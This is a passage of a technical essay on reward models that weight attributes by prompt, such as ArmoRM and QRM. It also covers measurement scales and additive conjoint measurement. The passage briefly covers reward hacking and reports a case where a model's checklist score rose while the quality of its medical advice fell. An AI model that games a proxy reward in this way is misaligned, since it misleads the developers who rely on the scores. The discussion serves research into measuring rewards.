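# Prompt-dependent weights in multi-attribute reward models, and what they leave of additive measurement

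## Background: reward models, attribute scores and kinds of scale

A reward model assigns a number, called a reward, to a language model's response to a user's prompt. A higher reward should mean that people would like the response better. Developers use reward models because much of what they want from a language model, such as sound advice or a readable explanation, has no automatic test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to people's judgments and then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. They also use reward models to pick the best of several responses.

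Some reward models score a response on several named qualities, such as correctness and safety, and use the weighted sum of those scores as the reward. In some of these models, the weights change with the prompt. This is sensible engineering, but it raises an old problem in measurement theory about what the scores on each quality mean and whether equal differences between them represent equal amounts of anything.

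### Learning a reward from comparisons

Raters usually do not hand out rewards. A rater sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. To get from picks to numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. Write $R(p,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $p$. The rule sets the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

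$$P(y \succ y' \mid p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(p,y) - R(p,y'))}}$$

or, in an equivalent form,

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = R(p,y) - R(p,y').$$

The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the first response's reward minus the second's. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design in detail. Developers add a small linear layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, the reward. They run the chosen and rejected responses through the model and compute a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule gives to the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores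 2 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so even adding a different constant for each prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. We therefore can't infer from a reward of 7 on a mathematics prompt and a reward of 4 on a medical one which user got the better answer. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for collecting such comparisons in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, but most preference data contain none.

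The size of a difference between rewards also depends on an assumption. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry rule by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, that each rater adds a personal deviation, and that the difference between two deviations follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a Gaussian distribution instead gives Thurstone's older model, which assigns somewhat different probabilities to the same rewards. None of this matters for picking the best response, since any increasing transformation of the reward would pick the same one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls a reward model a proxy and advises developers to judge it by its accuracy on new pairs and its downstream effect, rather than read the raw score as an absolute utility.

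### Why some models score attributes first

A single reward doesn't show why a response earned it. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fluent but inaccurate answer and an accurate but incomplete one can earn the same reward for different reasons. Attribute scores, each of which rates one named quality of a response, make those reasons visible. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward that owes 40% to helpfulness and 60% to length. Anyone who sees that split can tell that the model favours long answers, and can remove length's contribution to the reward.

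Researchers also hope that scoring separate attributes makes a reward harder to exploit. A language model in training may find responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking, and this should be harder with five qualities than with one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested this with prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. When they combined a single-score model with a separate attribute model, quality as judged by a stronger reference model kept rising, whereas it faltered with two earlier remedies. But when the task was to pick the best of many responses, the combination did worse than the single-score model alone, because the attribute model had been trained on too little data. Training both on one shared representation removed this disadvantage.

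Attribute scores come from ratings more often than from comparisons. A person or a large language model rates a response on each quality, say from 1 to 5, and developers fit the attribute scores to those ratings. Wang and colleagues had two language models rate 20,000 responses on accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, averaged the two ratings, and trained five small readouts to predict the averages. Their reward is the plain mean of the five scores, so an extra point on any attribute raises the reward by a fifth of a point, whatever the prompt.

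### What a weighted sum assumes

With fixed weights $w_i$ and attribute scores $r_i$, the reward is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n.$$

In such a sum, attributes trade off against one another at a constant rate. If correctness has weight 2 and politeness has weight 1, two extra points of politeness make up for one lost point of correctness, whether the answer is nearly perfect or terrible.

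Using a weighted sum as a reward can go badly wrong in practice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to give medical advice, using a weighted sum of many checklist criteria as the reward. Its score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Before any training, the researchers could see that editing an answer to name one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. A language model did all the scoring, so the figures reflect clinical judgment only indirectly, but two other comparisons that used no checklist also favoured the untrained model's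 medical answers.

The sum also ignores dependencies between criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes the sum for treating criteria as an unordered checklist, when credit for one may make sense only if another is met. For example, a well-formatted citation is worth little if the claim it supports is missing.

A weight of 2 means nothing until we know what a point is, because halving all the correctness scores and doubling their weight leaves every reward the same. Equal weights therefore do not guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures, for each criterion, the gap between the average score of responses that met it and the average score of those that did not. A criterion's effective weight is its nominal weight times this gap, and the gaps varied widely between criteria. Rescaling the scores to make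 all the gaps equal can make the ranking worse. On one dataset, it lowered the share of response groups that the sum ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a criterion with a small gap also stretches its noise. The choice of units therefore affects the ranking, and there is no obvious neutral choice.

As long as the weights stay fixed, one can avoid the issue by multiplying each weight into its score. The result is a sum of functions, one per attribute, with no separate weights. This is a standard step in decision analysis, and *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) describes it explicitly.

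Fixed weights, however, fit poorly with how people judge. Wang, Xiong and colleagues call them too rigid: safety should weigh heavily on a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all on a request for help with mathematics. Their model, ArmoRM, therefore has a gate, a network that reads the prompt and outputs one weight per attribute. The reward becomes

$$R(p,y) = g_1(p)\, r_1(p,y) + \dots + g_n(p)\, r_n(p,y),$$

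where $g_i(p)$ is the weight of attribute $i$ on prompt $p$. Now no single rescaling of the scores can swallow the weights, because the rescaling that works for prompt $p$ fails for prompt $q$.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether "a point of correctness" has a fixed size depends on the kind of scale the score forms. The usual classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing what they record.

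| Scale | Permitted change | What survives the change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | order | ranks in a race: 1, 2, 3 could as well be 1, 5, 40 |
| Interval | $x \to ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | order and ratios of differences | 10, 20 and 40 °C become 50, 68 and 104 °F |
| Ratio | $x \to ax$, with $a > 0$ | order, ratios of differences and ratios | 2 m and 4 m become 200 cm and 400 cm |

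On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but ratios of differences are meaningful. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and the corresponding Fahrenheit steps, 36 and 18 degrees, have the same ratio. Ratios of the temperatures themselves depend on the scale, since 40 is twice 20 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 104 and 68, have a ratio of about 1.5.

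Ratings from 1 to 5 may form only an ordinal scale, even though they look like an interval scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a seven-point scale of agreement, where the step from 5 to 6 is not guaranteed to be as large, in strength of opinion, as the step from 6 to 7. The same uncertainty applies to the scores of a model trained to predict such ratings.

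A weighted sum needs scores on interval scales, because otherwise the ranking of responses can depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. Suppose response A scores 5 on correctness and 2 on clarity, response B scores 3 on both, and both weights are 1. A wins by 7 to 6. If the correctness scores are only ordinal, we can relabel the 3 as 4.5 and keep the 5, since their order stays the same, but B then wins by 7.5 to 7. Changes that an interval scale permits preserve the ranking if the weights are adjusted to match. For example, if we double every correctness score, add 1 and halve the correctness weight, A still leads by 1.

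### Where the intervals could come from

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking raters for a quantity directly, namely how much money they would pay for a better response, on the grounds that five dollars means the same on every prompt. Additive conjoint measurement needs only a ranking. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that, under certain conditions, a ranking of combinations of two attributes is enough to fix equal intervals on each. The method assumes that one additive rule produces the whole ranking, but a gate supplies a different rule for every prompt. This raises the question of whether a gated model's attribute scores still have meaningful intervals, and whether anyone could check.

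Whether additivity holds depends on what is supposed to be additive. The model's formula is additive by construction, because the reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores whatever weights the gate outputs for a prompt.

The model's ranking of responses is another matter once we describe the responses from outside. An experimenter might write answers with no factual error or one, each in a plain and a warm tone, and let the model rank the four. The levels of error and tone are now facts about the texts, and nothing forces the model's correctness score to respond to errors alone. Suppose both weights are 1 and the model scores the answers like this:

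| Answer | Correctness score | Tone score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error, plain | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| No error, warm | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| One error, plain | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One error, warm | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Every reward here is a sum of attribute scores, yet warmth raises the reward of the accurate answer and lowers that of the inaccurate one. Adding a fixed value for errors to a fixed value for tone cannot reproduce that order. Real attribute scores do partly reflect other attributes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, for example, found that most of theirs were highly correlated with verbosity. *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, however, deliberately worsened responses on one attribute at a time, and each score fell most when its own attribute was worsened. That is encouraging, though the other scores may also have moved.

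People's preferences are a separate empirical matter, and a model's behaviour is only indirect evidence about them. It is also not obvious whose preferences to test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling comparisons from many raters produces a score that reflects how the data were put together, not a neutral human preference. Nor is it easy to tell from an example whether a preference is additive. If a physician would never trade a missed emergency for friendlier wording, a weighted sum can still represent that preference over a limited range of responses, provided the weight on the emergency is large enough. But a weighted sum of the individual steps cannot represent the preference of a physician who gives credit for a set of steps only when all of them are present, because completing one step then improves the answer only if the others are there.

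## How a gate turns attribute scores into one reward

ArmoRM computes a reward in three steps. First, linear readouts turn a prompt and response into 19 attribute scores. Next, a correction removes the part of each score that tracks the response's verbosity. Finally, the gate supplies the weights for adding up the corrected scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the readouts before the gate, so the gate had no influence on what the scores mean.

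### Nineteen scores from one frozen model

ArmoRM's backbone is Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which other researchers had already trained as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze it and replaced its final layer. As the backbone processes a prompt followed by a response, it computes a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token. The vector at the last token, $h(p,y)$, can reflect the whole exchange, and each attribute score is a linear function of it:

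$$r_i(p,y) = a_i \cdot h(p,y).$$

Training finds the 19 coefficient vectors $a_i$ that minimize the squared error between the scores and a set of ratings. With the backbone frozen, this is ordinary linear regression and runs on a CPU.

The ratings come from eight datasets. HelpSteer, rated by 200 people in the United States, supplies helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4, supplies five more attributes. The others supply one attribute for safety, five for computer code and three for overall quality. The developers mapped every rating linearly onto a range from 0 to 1 and kept near-duplicate attributes separate. For instance, HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness remain two attributes because different judges rated them under different instructions.

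No response in the merged data has all 19 ratings, and the loss skips the missing ones. Each readout therefore learns only from responses that were rated on its attribute, but the finished model applies all 19 readouts to every response. For example, it scores a poem for code readability even though no poems in the training data were rated on that attribute.

The developers' public RLHFlow documentation gives an example in which the readouts score a list of synonyms for "beautiful". Human ratings on HelpSteer's five attributes were 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2, and the readouts predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3.

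### Taking out verbosity

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity. The gate's weights cannot be negative, so no choice of weights could cancel this shared tendency. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score $r_v$ from every attribute score before the gate comes in:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i r_v.$$

They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback data. Each $\lambda_i$ is the same for all prompts, so the corrected score may still rise or fall with length among the responses to a single prompt.

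For verbosity itself, the formula gives $(1-\lambda_v)\,r_v$. This is perfectly correlated with verbosity, positively or negatively, unless $\lambda_v = 1$, which makes the corrected score zero for every response. A constant's correlation is undefined, so the condition doesn't strictly determine $\lambda_v$, but 1 is the natural reading.

### Weights from the prompt alone

The backbone processes text from left to right, so the vector at the last token of the prompt, $h(p)$, cannot depend on the response. The gate takes this vector as its input. It is a small network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and it outputs one number $z_i$ per attribute. A softmax turns these numbers into weights:

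$$g_i(p) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_{19}}}.$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the gate can raise one attribute's weight only by lowering others. The reward is

$$R(p,y) = \sum_i g_i(p)\, r'_i(p,y),$$

and every response to the same prompt gets the same weights. Some later gates also read the response, which changes matters considerably.

To train the gate, the developers freeze the readouts and use about a million preference pairs from ten datasets. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with one extra number, a scaling factor $\beta$:

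$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(p,y^+) - R(p,y^-))}},$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Nobody tells the gate what the right weights are. It has to infer them from the choices, and the derivative of the loss shows how. Let $d_i$ be the chosen response's lead on corrected attribute $i$, let $\bar d$ be the average lead under the current weights, and let $P$ be the probability that the model gives to the actual choice. Then

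$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \beta\,(1-P)\,g_i(p)\,(d_i - \bar d).$$

Training on each pair shifts weight towards the attributes on which the chosen response had an above-average lead, and the shift is larger if the model ranked the pair wrongly. If people reject dangerous answers to a certain kind of prompt, the weight on safety should increase for such prompts. But the weight on any other score that happens to predict the choices will increase just as readily.

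The factor $\beta$ scales up the raw rewards because they are very close together. The attribute scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, and a weighted average of them varies even less. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the inner workings of reward models, reports average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 between preferred and rejected responses for ArmoRM. With a gap of 0.08 and no scaling, the Bradley-Terry rule predicts the choice with a probability of only 52%, so the loss would stay high even if the model ranked every pair correctly. Training starts with $\beta = 100$, which raises the probability for the same gap to more than 99.9%, and then adjusts $\beta$ along with the gate. Since $\beta$ is positive and the same for all prompts, it doesn't change which response ranks higher. Training the gate took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

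### One response under two prompts

This example uses invented numbers and a model with only three attributes: correctness, safety and verbosity. The response is a paragraph that explains how a pin-tumbler lock works and how people pick one. It could answer prompt $p$, "How does a door lock work?", or prompt $q$, "How do I get into my neighbour's flat without a key?" In a real model, the attribute scores would differ between the two prompts, because the readouts process the prompt and response together. The example keeps the scores the same to isolate the effect of the gate.

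| | Correctness | Safety | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute score | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| $\lambda_i$ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Corrected score | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Weight on prompt $p$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on prompt $q$ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The reward on $p$ is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.595$, and on $q$ it is $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.35 = 0.385$. The drop means little, because the training pairs never compare responses to different prompts. The gate matters when this paragraph is compared with another answer to the same prompt. An answer that scores 0.1 higher on safety gets 0.01 more reward for it on $p$ and 0.07 more on $q$.

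The gate also changes how much the model dislikes length. To see this, collect the terms of the reward that contain the original verbosity score:

$$R(p,y) = \sum_{i \ne v} g_i(p)\, r_i(p,y) + \Big[ (1-\lambda_v)\,g_v(p) - \sum_{i \ne v} \lambda_i\, g_i(p) \Big]\, r_v(p,y).$$

If $\lambda_v = 1$, the first term in the brackets disappears, and the coefficient on verbosity is

$$-\sum_{i \ne v} \lambda_i\, g_i(p).$$

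Each $\lambda_i$ is constant, but the weights vary with the prompt, so the penalty on length does too. In the example, it is $-(0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1) = -0.33$ on $p$ and $-(0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.7) = -0.15$ on $q$. The same extra verbosity lowers the reward more than twice as much on $p$, because correctness needed a larger correction than safety did and has more weight there. The developers did not design this variation, but it could be useful, since people want long answers to some questions and short answers to others, and the gate can learn to exploit it.

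If $\lambda_v = 1$, the corrected verbosity score is always zero, so any weight the gate gives to verbosity is taken from the other attributes and adds nothing to the reward. If that weight rises from 0 to 0.5 while the others keep their proportions, all differences between rewards on that prompt shrink by half. The ranking stays the same, but the predicted probabilities move towards 50%. The gate can therefore make the model less confident on some prompts than on others, even though the weights always sum to 1.

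### The coefficients of the released model

RLHFlow reports the three largest coefficients for the prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful", after applying the verbosity correction: 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. The gate's own weights are never negative, so the minus sign must come from the correction, as the derivation predicts. The value −0.109 does not establish that $\lambda_v$ is 1, because if the developers had left verbosity uncorrected, its coefficient would be $g_v(p)$ minus the same sum, which could also equal −0.109. The release includes the matrix of corrections, so anyone who downloads the model can check $\lambda_v$ directly.

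The largest coefficient is more surprising than the negative one, because a question about synonyms has nothing to do with code and no rater judged such answers for code complexity. Evidently this readout's score for ordinary prose helps predict which answers people prefer, so the gate gives it weight. An attribute's name describes the ratings that trained its readout, and it may be a poor guide to what the weight rewards on prompts unlike those that were rated. That weakens the claim that a gated reward is easy to interpret, although one prompt can't show how common such cases are.

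### A gate for whole distributions

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) keeps ArmoRM's backbone, attributes and verbosity corrections but replaces each attribute score with an estimated distribution. If people disagree about whether an answer is safe, a single score can only fall somewhere between their ratings. Dorka's model, QRM, predicts 19 quantiles per attribute, from the 5% to the 95% level. The 90% quantile is the value that nine ratings in ten should fall below. To learn it, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

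QRM's gate outputs one weight per attribute and applies it to all of that attribute's quantiles. If $Q_i(\tau)$ is the quantile of attribute $i$ at level $\tau$, the combined quantile is

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_i g_i(p)\, Q_i(\tau).$$

Dorka uses the mean of this combined distribution to rank responses and train the gate. Averaging over the quantile levels and summing over the attributes can be done in either order, so this mean equals $\sum_i g_i(p)\, \bar Q_i$, where $\bar Q_i$ is the average of attribute $i$'s quantiles. This is ArmoRM's formula with a different estimate of each attribute score, so prompt-dependent weights have the same effects on QRM's scores as on ArmoRM's.

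Averaging quantiles does not produce a mixture, although Dorka describes the combined distribution as one. Suppose an answer is certain to score 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and the two attributes have equal weight. A mixture would put half its probability on 0 and half on 1, whereas averaging the quantiles puts all of it on 0.5. Averaging therefore removes conflict between attributes from the final distribution, but it can preserve disagreement about a single attribute.

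The distribution matters when the reward applies a curved function to it. Dorka trained one language model on the mean and another on a reward that transforms each combined quantile before averaging, so that low values count for more. This second reward is no longer a weighted sum of attribute scores. The language model trained on it had higher values in the bottom quarter of the distribution and about the same mean, but QRM supplied both the training reward and these measurements.

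### Models with fixed weights

Other multi-attribute models have no gate. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 is a dataset of about 20,000 human-rated responses, and the reward models trained on it combine attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity with one set of weights. Dorka calls these weights predefined, while Zhang and colleagues say the developers tuned them. Both can be true if the developers chose the weights once and then applied them to every prompt.

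*Multi-Head ProbeRM* has no gate either, and its reward is the plain mean of five scores. Wang, Wu and colleagues adapted Qwen3, an open-weight language model, to 95,017 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and then froze it. The five readouts take input from six layers of the network, and a final step limits each score to between 1 and 5. All five attributes come from a single list of 25 criteria, so the scores at least share their raters and rating range. ArmoRM's 19 attributes come from raters who used different instructions and scales, which leaves learned weights more inconsistencies to correct. As the developers of *Multi-Head ProbeRM* acknowledge, the drawback is that its criteria stay the same whatever the user asks.

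### Does the gate make the reward more accurate?

Most of the published evidence comes from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the better response the higher reward. The overall score is a weighted average of four main categories and a collection of older test sets, which counts half as much as each category. ArmoRM scored 89.0 and a Bradley-Terry model on Llama-3 8B scored 83.6, but the 5.4-point gap can't be attributed to the gate alone. ArmoRM uses that Bradley-Terry model as its backbone and adds 19 readouts trained on 585,400 rated examples (by Zhang and colleagues' count), the verbosity correction, and a gate trained on another million pairs.

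In the published version of the ArmoRM paper, Wang, Xiong and colleagues isolated the gate's effect by learning a single set of 19 weights for all prompts in the same setup, with the same readouts and verbosity correction. The model with fixed weights scored 84.9. Attribute scores with fixed weights therefore account for 1.3 points of the improvement over the backbone, and letting the weights depend on the prompt accounts for the other 4.1.

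Zhang and colleagues provide a second comparison, with their jointly trained model SMORM. On the same 7-billion-parameter base model and data, the plain mean of the attribute scores got 79.9 on RewardBench's four main categories, and a gate built on ArmoRM's pattern got 89.0. This 9.1-point gain is larger than ArmoRM's, but the baseline is weaker. In a plain mean, an extra point of verbosity counts as much as an extra point of correctness, and even fixed learned weights could have corrected that. The gain therefore combines the benefit of learning weights with the benefit of varying them by prompt.

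| Model and weights | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, fixed learned weights | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| ArmoRM, gate | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| SMORM 7B, plain mean | 94.4 | 61.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 |
| SMORM 7B, gate | 95.0 | 80.5 | 91.6 | 89.0 |

In both models, the gate helped most on Chat Hard, the category of difficult conversational pairs. For ArmoRM, this category accounts for about 3.2 points of the 4.1-point gain. Safety, the developers' main example of why weights should vary, improved by only 2 points, and ordinary chat got 2.5 points worse. A gate seems able to improve accuracy a good deal, but it is less clear that it does so by giving more weight to the qualities that matter for a prompt. ArmoRM's gate has about six million parameters, compared with 19 for the fixed weights, and it controls the penalty on length as well as the balance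 between attributes. Some of the gain could come from penalizing length more on some prompts than on others. An experiment that held the verbosity coefficient constant while the other weights varied would show how much.

Comparisons between separately developed models are much weaker evidence about what a gate adds. QRM scored 91.2 on the four main categories against ArmoRM's 90.8, but both have gates. A HelpSteer2 model with fixed weights scored 89.3 on the full benchmark, just above ArmoRM's 89.0. Its base model has 340 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as ArmoRM's. A 70-billion-parameter version scored 86.3. These results suggest that a gate can make up for a smaller model, but the training data differ too.

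*Multi-Head ProbeRM* might look like evidence against gating. Its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68.06 on four benchmarks, while ArmoRM averaged 60.01:

| Benchmark | ProbeRM-8B | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 69.51 | 65.41 |
| JudgeBench | 65.32 | 53.39 |
| RM-Bench | 73.00 | 67.64 |
| xf-edu-preference | 64.40 | 53.60 |

However, the two models differ in nearly everything else, including the base model, the preference pairs, the raters and the layers that feed the readouts. The language of the tests also matters, because half of xf-edu-preference, a set of teachers' judgments, concerns lessons in Chinese language arts, whereas ArmoRM's developers worked mainly with English.

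Wang, Wu and colleagues' experiments on their own model suggest that it outscores ArmoRM mainly because of its base model and ratings. Their adapted Qwen3 averaged 62.46 before it had any attribute scores, already higher than ArmoRM. A single readout trained to predict the mean of the five ratings reached 66.98, so splitting it into five added only about 1.1 points. A simple average of good attribute scores can therefore beat an older gated model, but they did not test whether adding a gate to the five scores would improve the result further.

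### How much the weights vary

The accuracy results imply that ArmoRM's weights vary enough between prompts to reverse a fair number of rankings. If the gate produced nearly the same weights every time, it would have scored about the same as the fixed weights. Direct measurements of this variation are scarce. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report accuracies but no distribution of weights, and RLHFlow gives coefficients for only one prompt.

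In an ordinary reward model, the reward measures how far the backbone's final vector extends in one fixed direction, and the methods in Nadaf's *reward-lens* library rely on that direction. A sum of linear readouts with fixed weights also has such a direction. ArmoRM's direction changes with the gate's weights, so the library uses the average of the 19 readout vectors by default. Nadaf found that ArmoRM's preferences formed at much more variable depths in the network than a single-score model's, and attributes this to the gated design. But if the measurements used the default direction, they left out the gate, and the variability must have another source.

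Listing the weights isn't enough to measure the variation properly, because a seemingly large change, such as shifting weight from HelpSteer's helpfulness to UltraFeedback's helpfulness, might have almost no effect on the reward. A better measure would be to average the gate's weights over many prompts and count how many pairs of responses change order when ranked with that average instead of each prompt's own weights. This experiment would be easy, since ArmoRM's model weights are public and the gate takes little compute to run.

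## How an order alone can fix intervals

Additive conjoint measurement starts from an order of profiles, each of which lists a response's level on every attribute. Gérard Debreu published a theorem of this kind in 1960, and Luce and Tukey independently proved a more general one in 1964. Both theorems concern a single order, so suppose for now that the prompt is fixed.

Write $(a,s)$ for a response with correctness level $a$ and brevity level $s$. The symbol $\succsim$ means "at least as good as", $\succ$ means "better than" and $\sim$ marks a tie. An additive representation consists of two functions, $f_1$ for correctness and $f_2$ for brevity, such that

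$$(a,s) \succsim (b,t) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f_1(a) + f_2(s) \ge f_1(b) + f_2(t).$$

Each function already includes its own weight, so there are no separate weights. The order can come from a person or a reward model, but only the order matters, not any numbers behind it.

### Using brevity as a ruler

We can measure a long rod by laying identical short rods end to end beside it and counting them. The physicist Norman Campbell, writing in the 1920s, treated such an operation as essential to basic measurement, but nobody can lay the correctness of one answer end to end with that of another. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction for analysts of decisions with several criteria, Bouyssou and Pirlot explain how to measure without this operation. They use a fixed step on one attribute, in place of the short rod, to mark off equal steps on a second attribute.

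Suppose a user asks for a timeline of 100 historical events. The responses differ in how many dates are right and in how long they are. Take the saving from 3,000 to 2,400 words as the ruler. Start with a response that has 50 right dates in 2,400 words, and look for a 3,000-word response that is exactly as good. Say it needs 60 right dates. Now start again from 60 right dates in 2,400 words, find the next tie, and continue. With invented numbers, the ties might be

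$$
\begin{aligned}
(50,\ 2400) &\sim (60,\ 3000),\\
(60,\ 2400) &\sim (72,\ 3000),\\
(72,\ 2400) &\sim (86,\ 3000).
\end{aligned}
$$

If an additive representation exists, the first tie implies that

$$f_1(60) - f_1(50) = f_2(2400) - f_2(3000).$$

The other two ties give the same equation with $f_1(72) - f_1(60)$ and $f_1(86) - f_1(72)$ on the left. All three steps in correctness therefore equal the same step in brevity, and so one another. Levels spaced like this form a standard sequence. If we set $f_1(50) = 0$ and use the brevity step as the unit, the four levels have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3.

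The steps contain 10, 12 and 14 dates, so each additional right date adds a little less value for this judge. The number of right dates is therefore not an interval scale of the value of correctness to this judge.

A judge can locate a tie by trial, just by picking the better of two responses each time, without estimating how much better it is. If the 3,000-word response loses with 59 right dates and wins with 61, the tie is at about 60. These ties restrict the numbers far more than a ranking of the correctness levels would. With only the ranking, we could relabel 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 1, 2 and 5. The ties rule this out, because a response with 72 right dates in 2,400 words ties with one that has 86 in 3,000 words, but the new labels would give the first a total of 2 + 1 = 3 and the second a total of 5.

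Decision analysts seldom use this procedure because an error in one tie shifts every later level and because, as Bouyssou and Pirlot add, people's judgments of indifference are less firm than their preferences. A reward model gives the same response the same reward every time, but someone still has to write the responses.

### What the order must satisfy

So far the example has assumed that a sum exists. To see how that could be false, mark off brevity in the same way, with the step from 50 to 60 right dates as the ruler. Suppose that $(50, 2000) \sim (60, 2400)$. Then 3,000, 2,400 and 2,000 words have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the totals are:

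| Right dates | 3,000 words | 2,400 words | 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 72 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 86 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Responses with equal totals should tie. Those with a total of 2 do, because $(72, 3000)$ and $(50, 2000)$ both tie with $(60, 2400)$ by construction. Among those with a total of 3, $(86, 3000)$ ties with $(72, 2400)$ by construction, but nobody has yet compared either with $(60, 2000)$. The table predicts that all three tie, but the judge might disagree. An additive representation exists only if all such predictions are correct, and the theorem gives conditions under which they are.

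The judge must first have a weak order, meaning that any two profiles are comparable and that if $(a,s) \succsim (b,t)$ and $(b,t) \succsim (c,u)$, then $(a,s) \succsim (c,u)$. People can violate the second condition when differences are small. A reader might find 2,400 words as good as 2,420, 2,420 as good as 2,440, and so on, yet prefer 2,400 to 3,000. A reward model always has a weak order of responses, because it gives each one a number. It may not have a weak order of profiles, since two timelines with the same length and the same number of right dates may earn different rewards for some other reason.

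Independence requires that the order of levels on one attribute stay the same wherever we hold the other:

$$\text{if } (a,s) \succsim (b,s) \text{ for some } s, \text{ then } (a,t) \succsim (b,t) \text{ for every } t,$$

and likewise with the attributes exchanged. A judge violates it by preferring the longer of two timelines when most dates are right, because the extra text is informative, but the shorter when most are wrong. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes. In this case, counting true and false statements separately might restore independence.

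Double cancellation is what the untested prediction needs. For any correctness levels $a, b, c$ and brevity levels $s, t, u$,

$$\text{if } (a,t) \succsim (b,s) \text{ and } (b,u) \succsim (c,t), \text{ then } (a,u) \succsim (c,s).$$

When we add the two inequalities that an additive representation would give, $f_1(b)$ and $f_2(t)$ cancel because they appear on both sides, which leaves the conclusion. For example, suppose that cutting 3,000 words to 2,400 makes up for having 50 right dates instead of 60, and that cutting 2,400 words to 2,000 makes up for having 60 instead of 72. Then cutting 3,000 words to 2,000 must make up for having 50 instead of 72. This does not follow from transitivity and independence. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an order of nine profiles that satisfies both and has no additive representation.

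The Thomsen condition, which is double cancellation for ties, confirms the prediction in the table. Since $(72, 3000) \sim (50, 2000)$ and $(50, 2400) \sim (60, 3000)$, we can cancel 50 right dates and 3,000 words to get $(72, 2400) \sim (60, 2000)$.

Building the sequences also required that the ties exist. Restricted solvability guarantees this:

$$\text{if } (a,s) \succsim (c,t) \succsim (b,s), \text{ then } (d,s) \sim (c,t) \text{ for some level } d,$$

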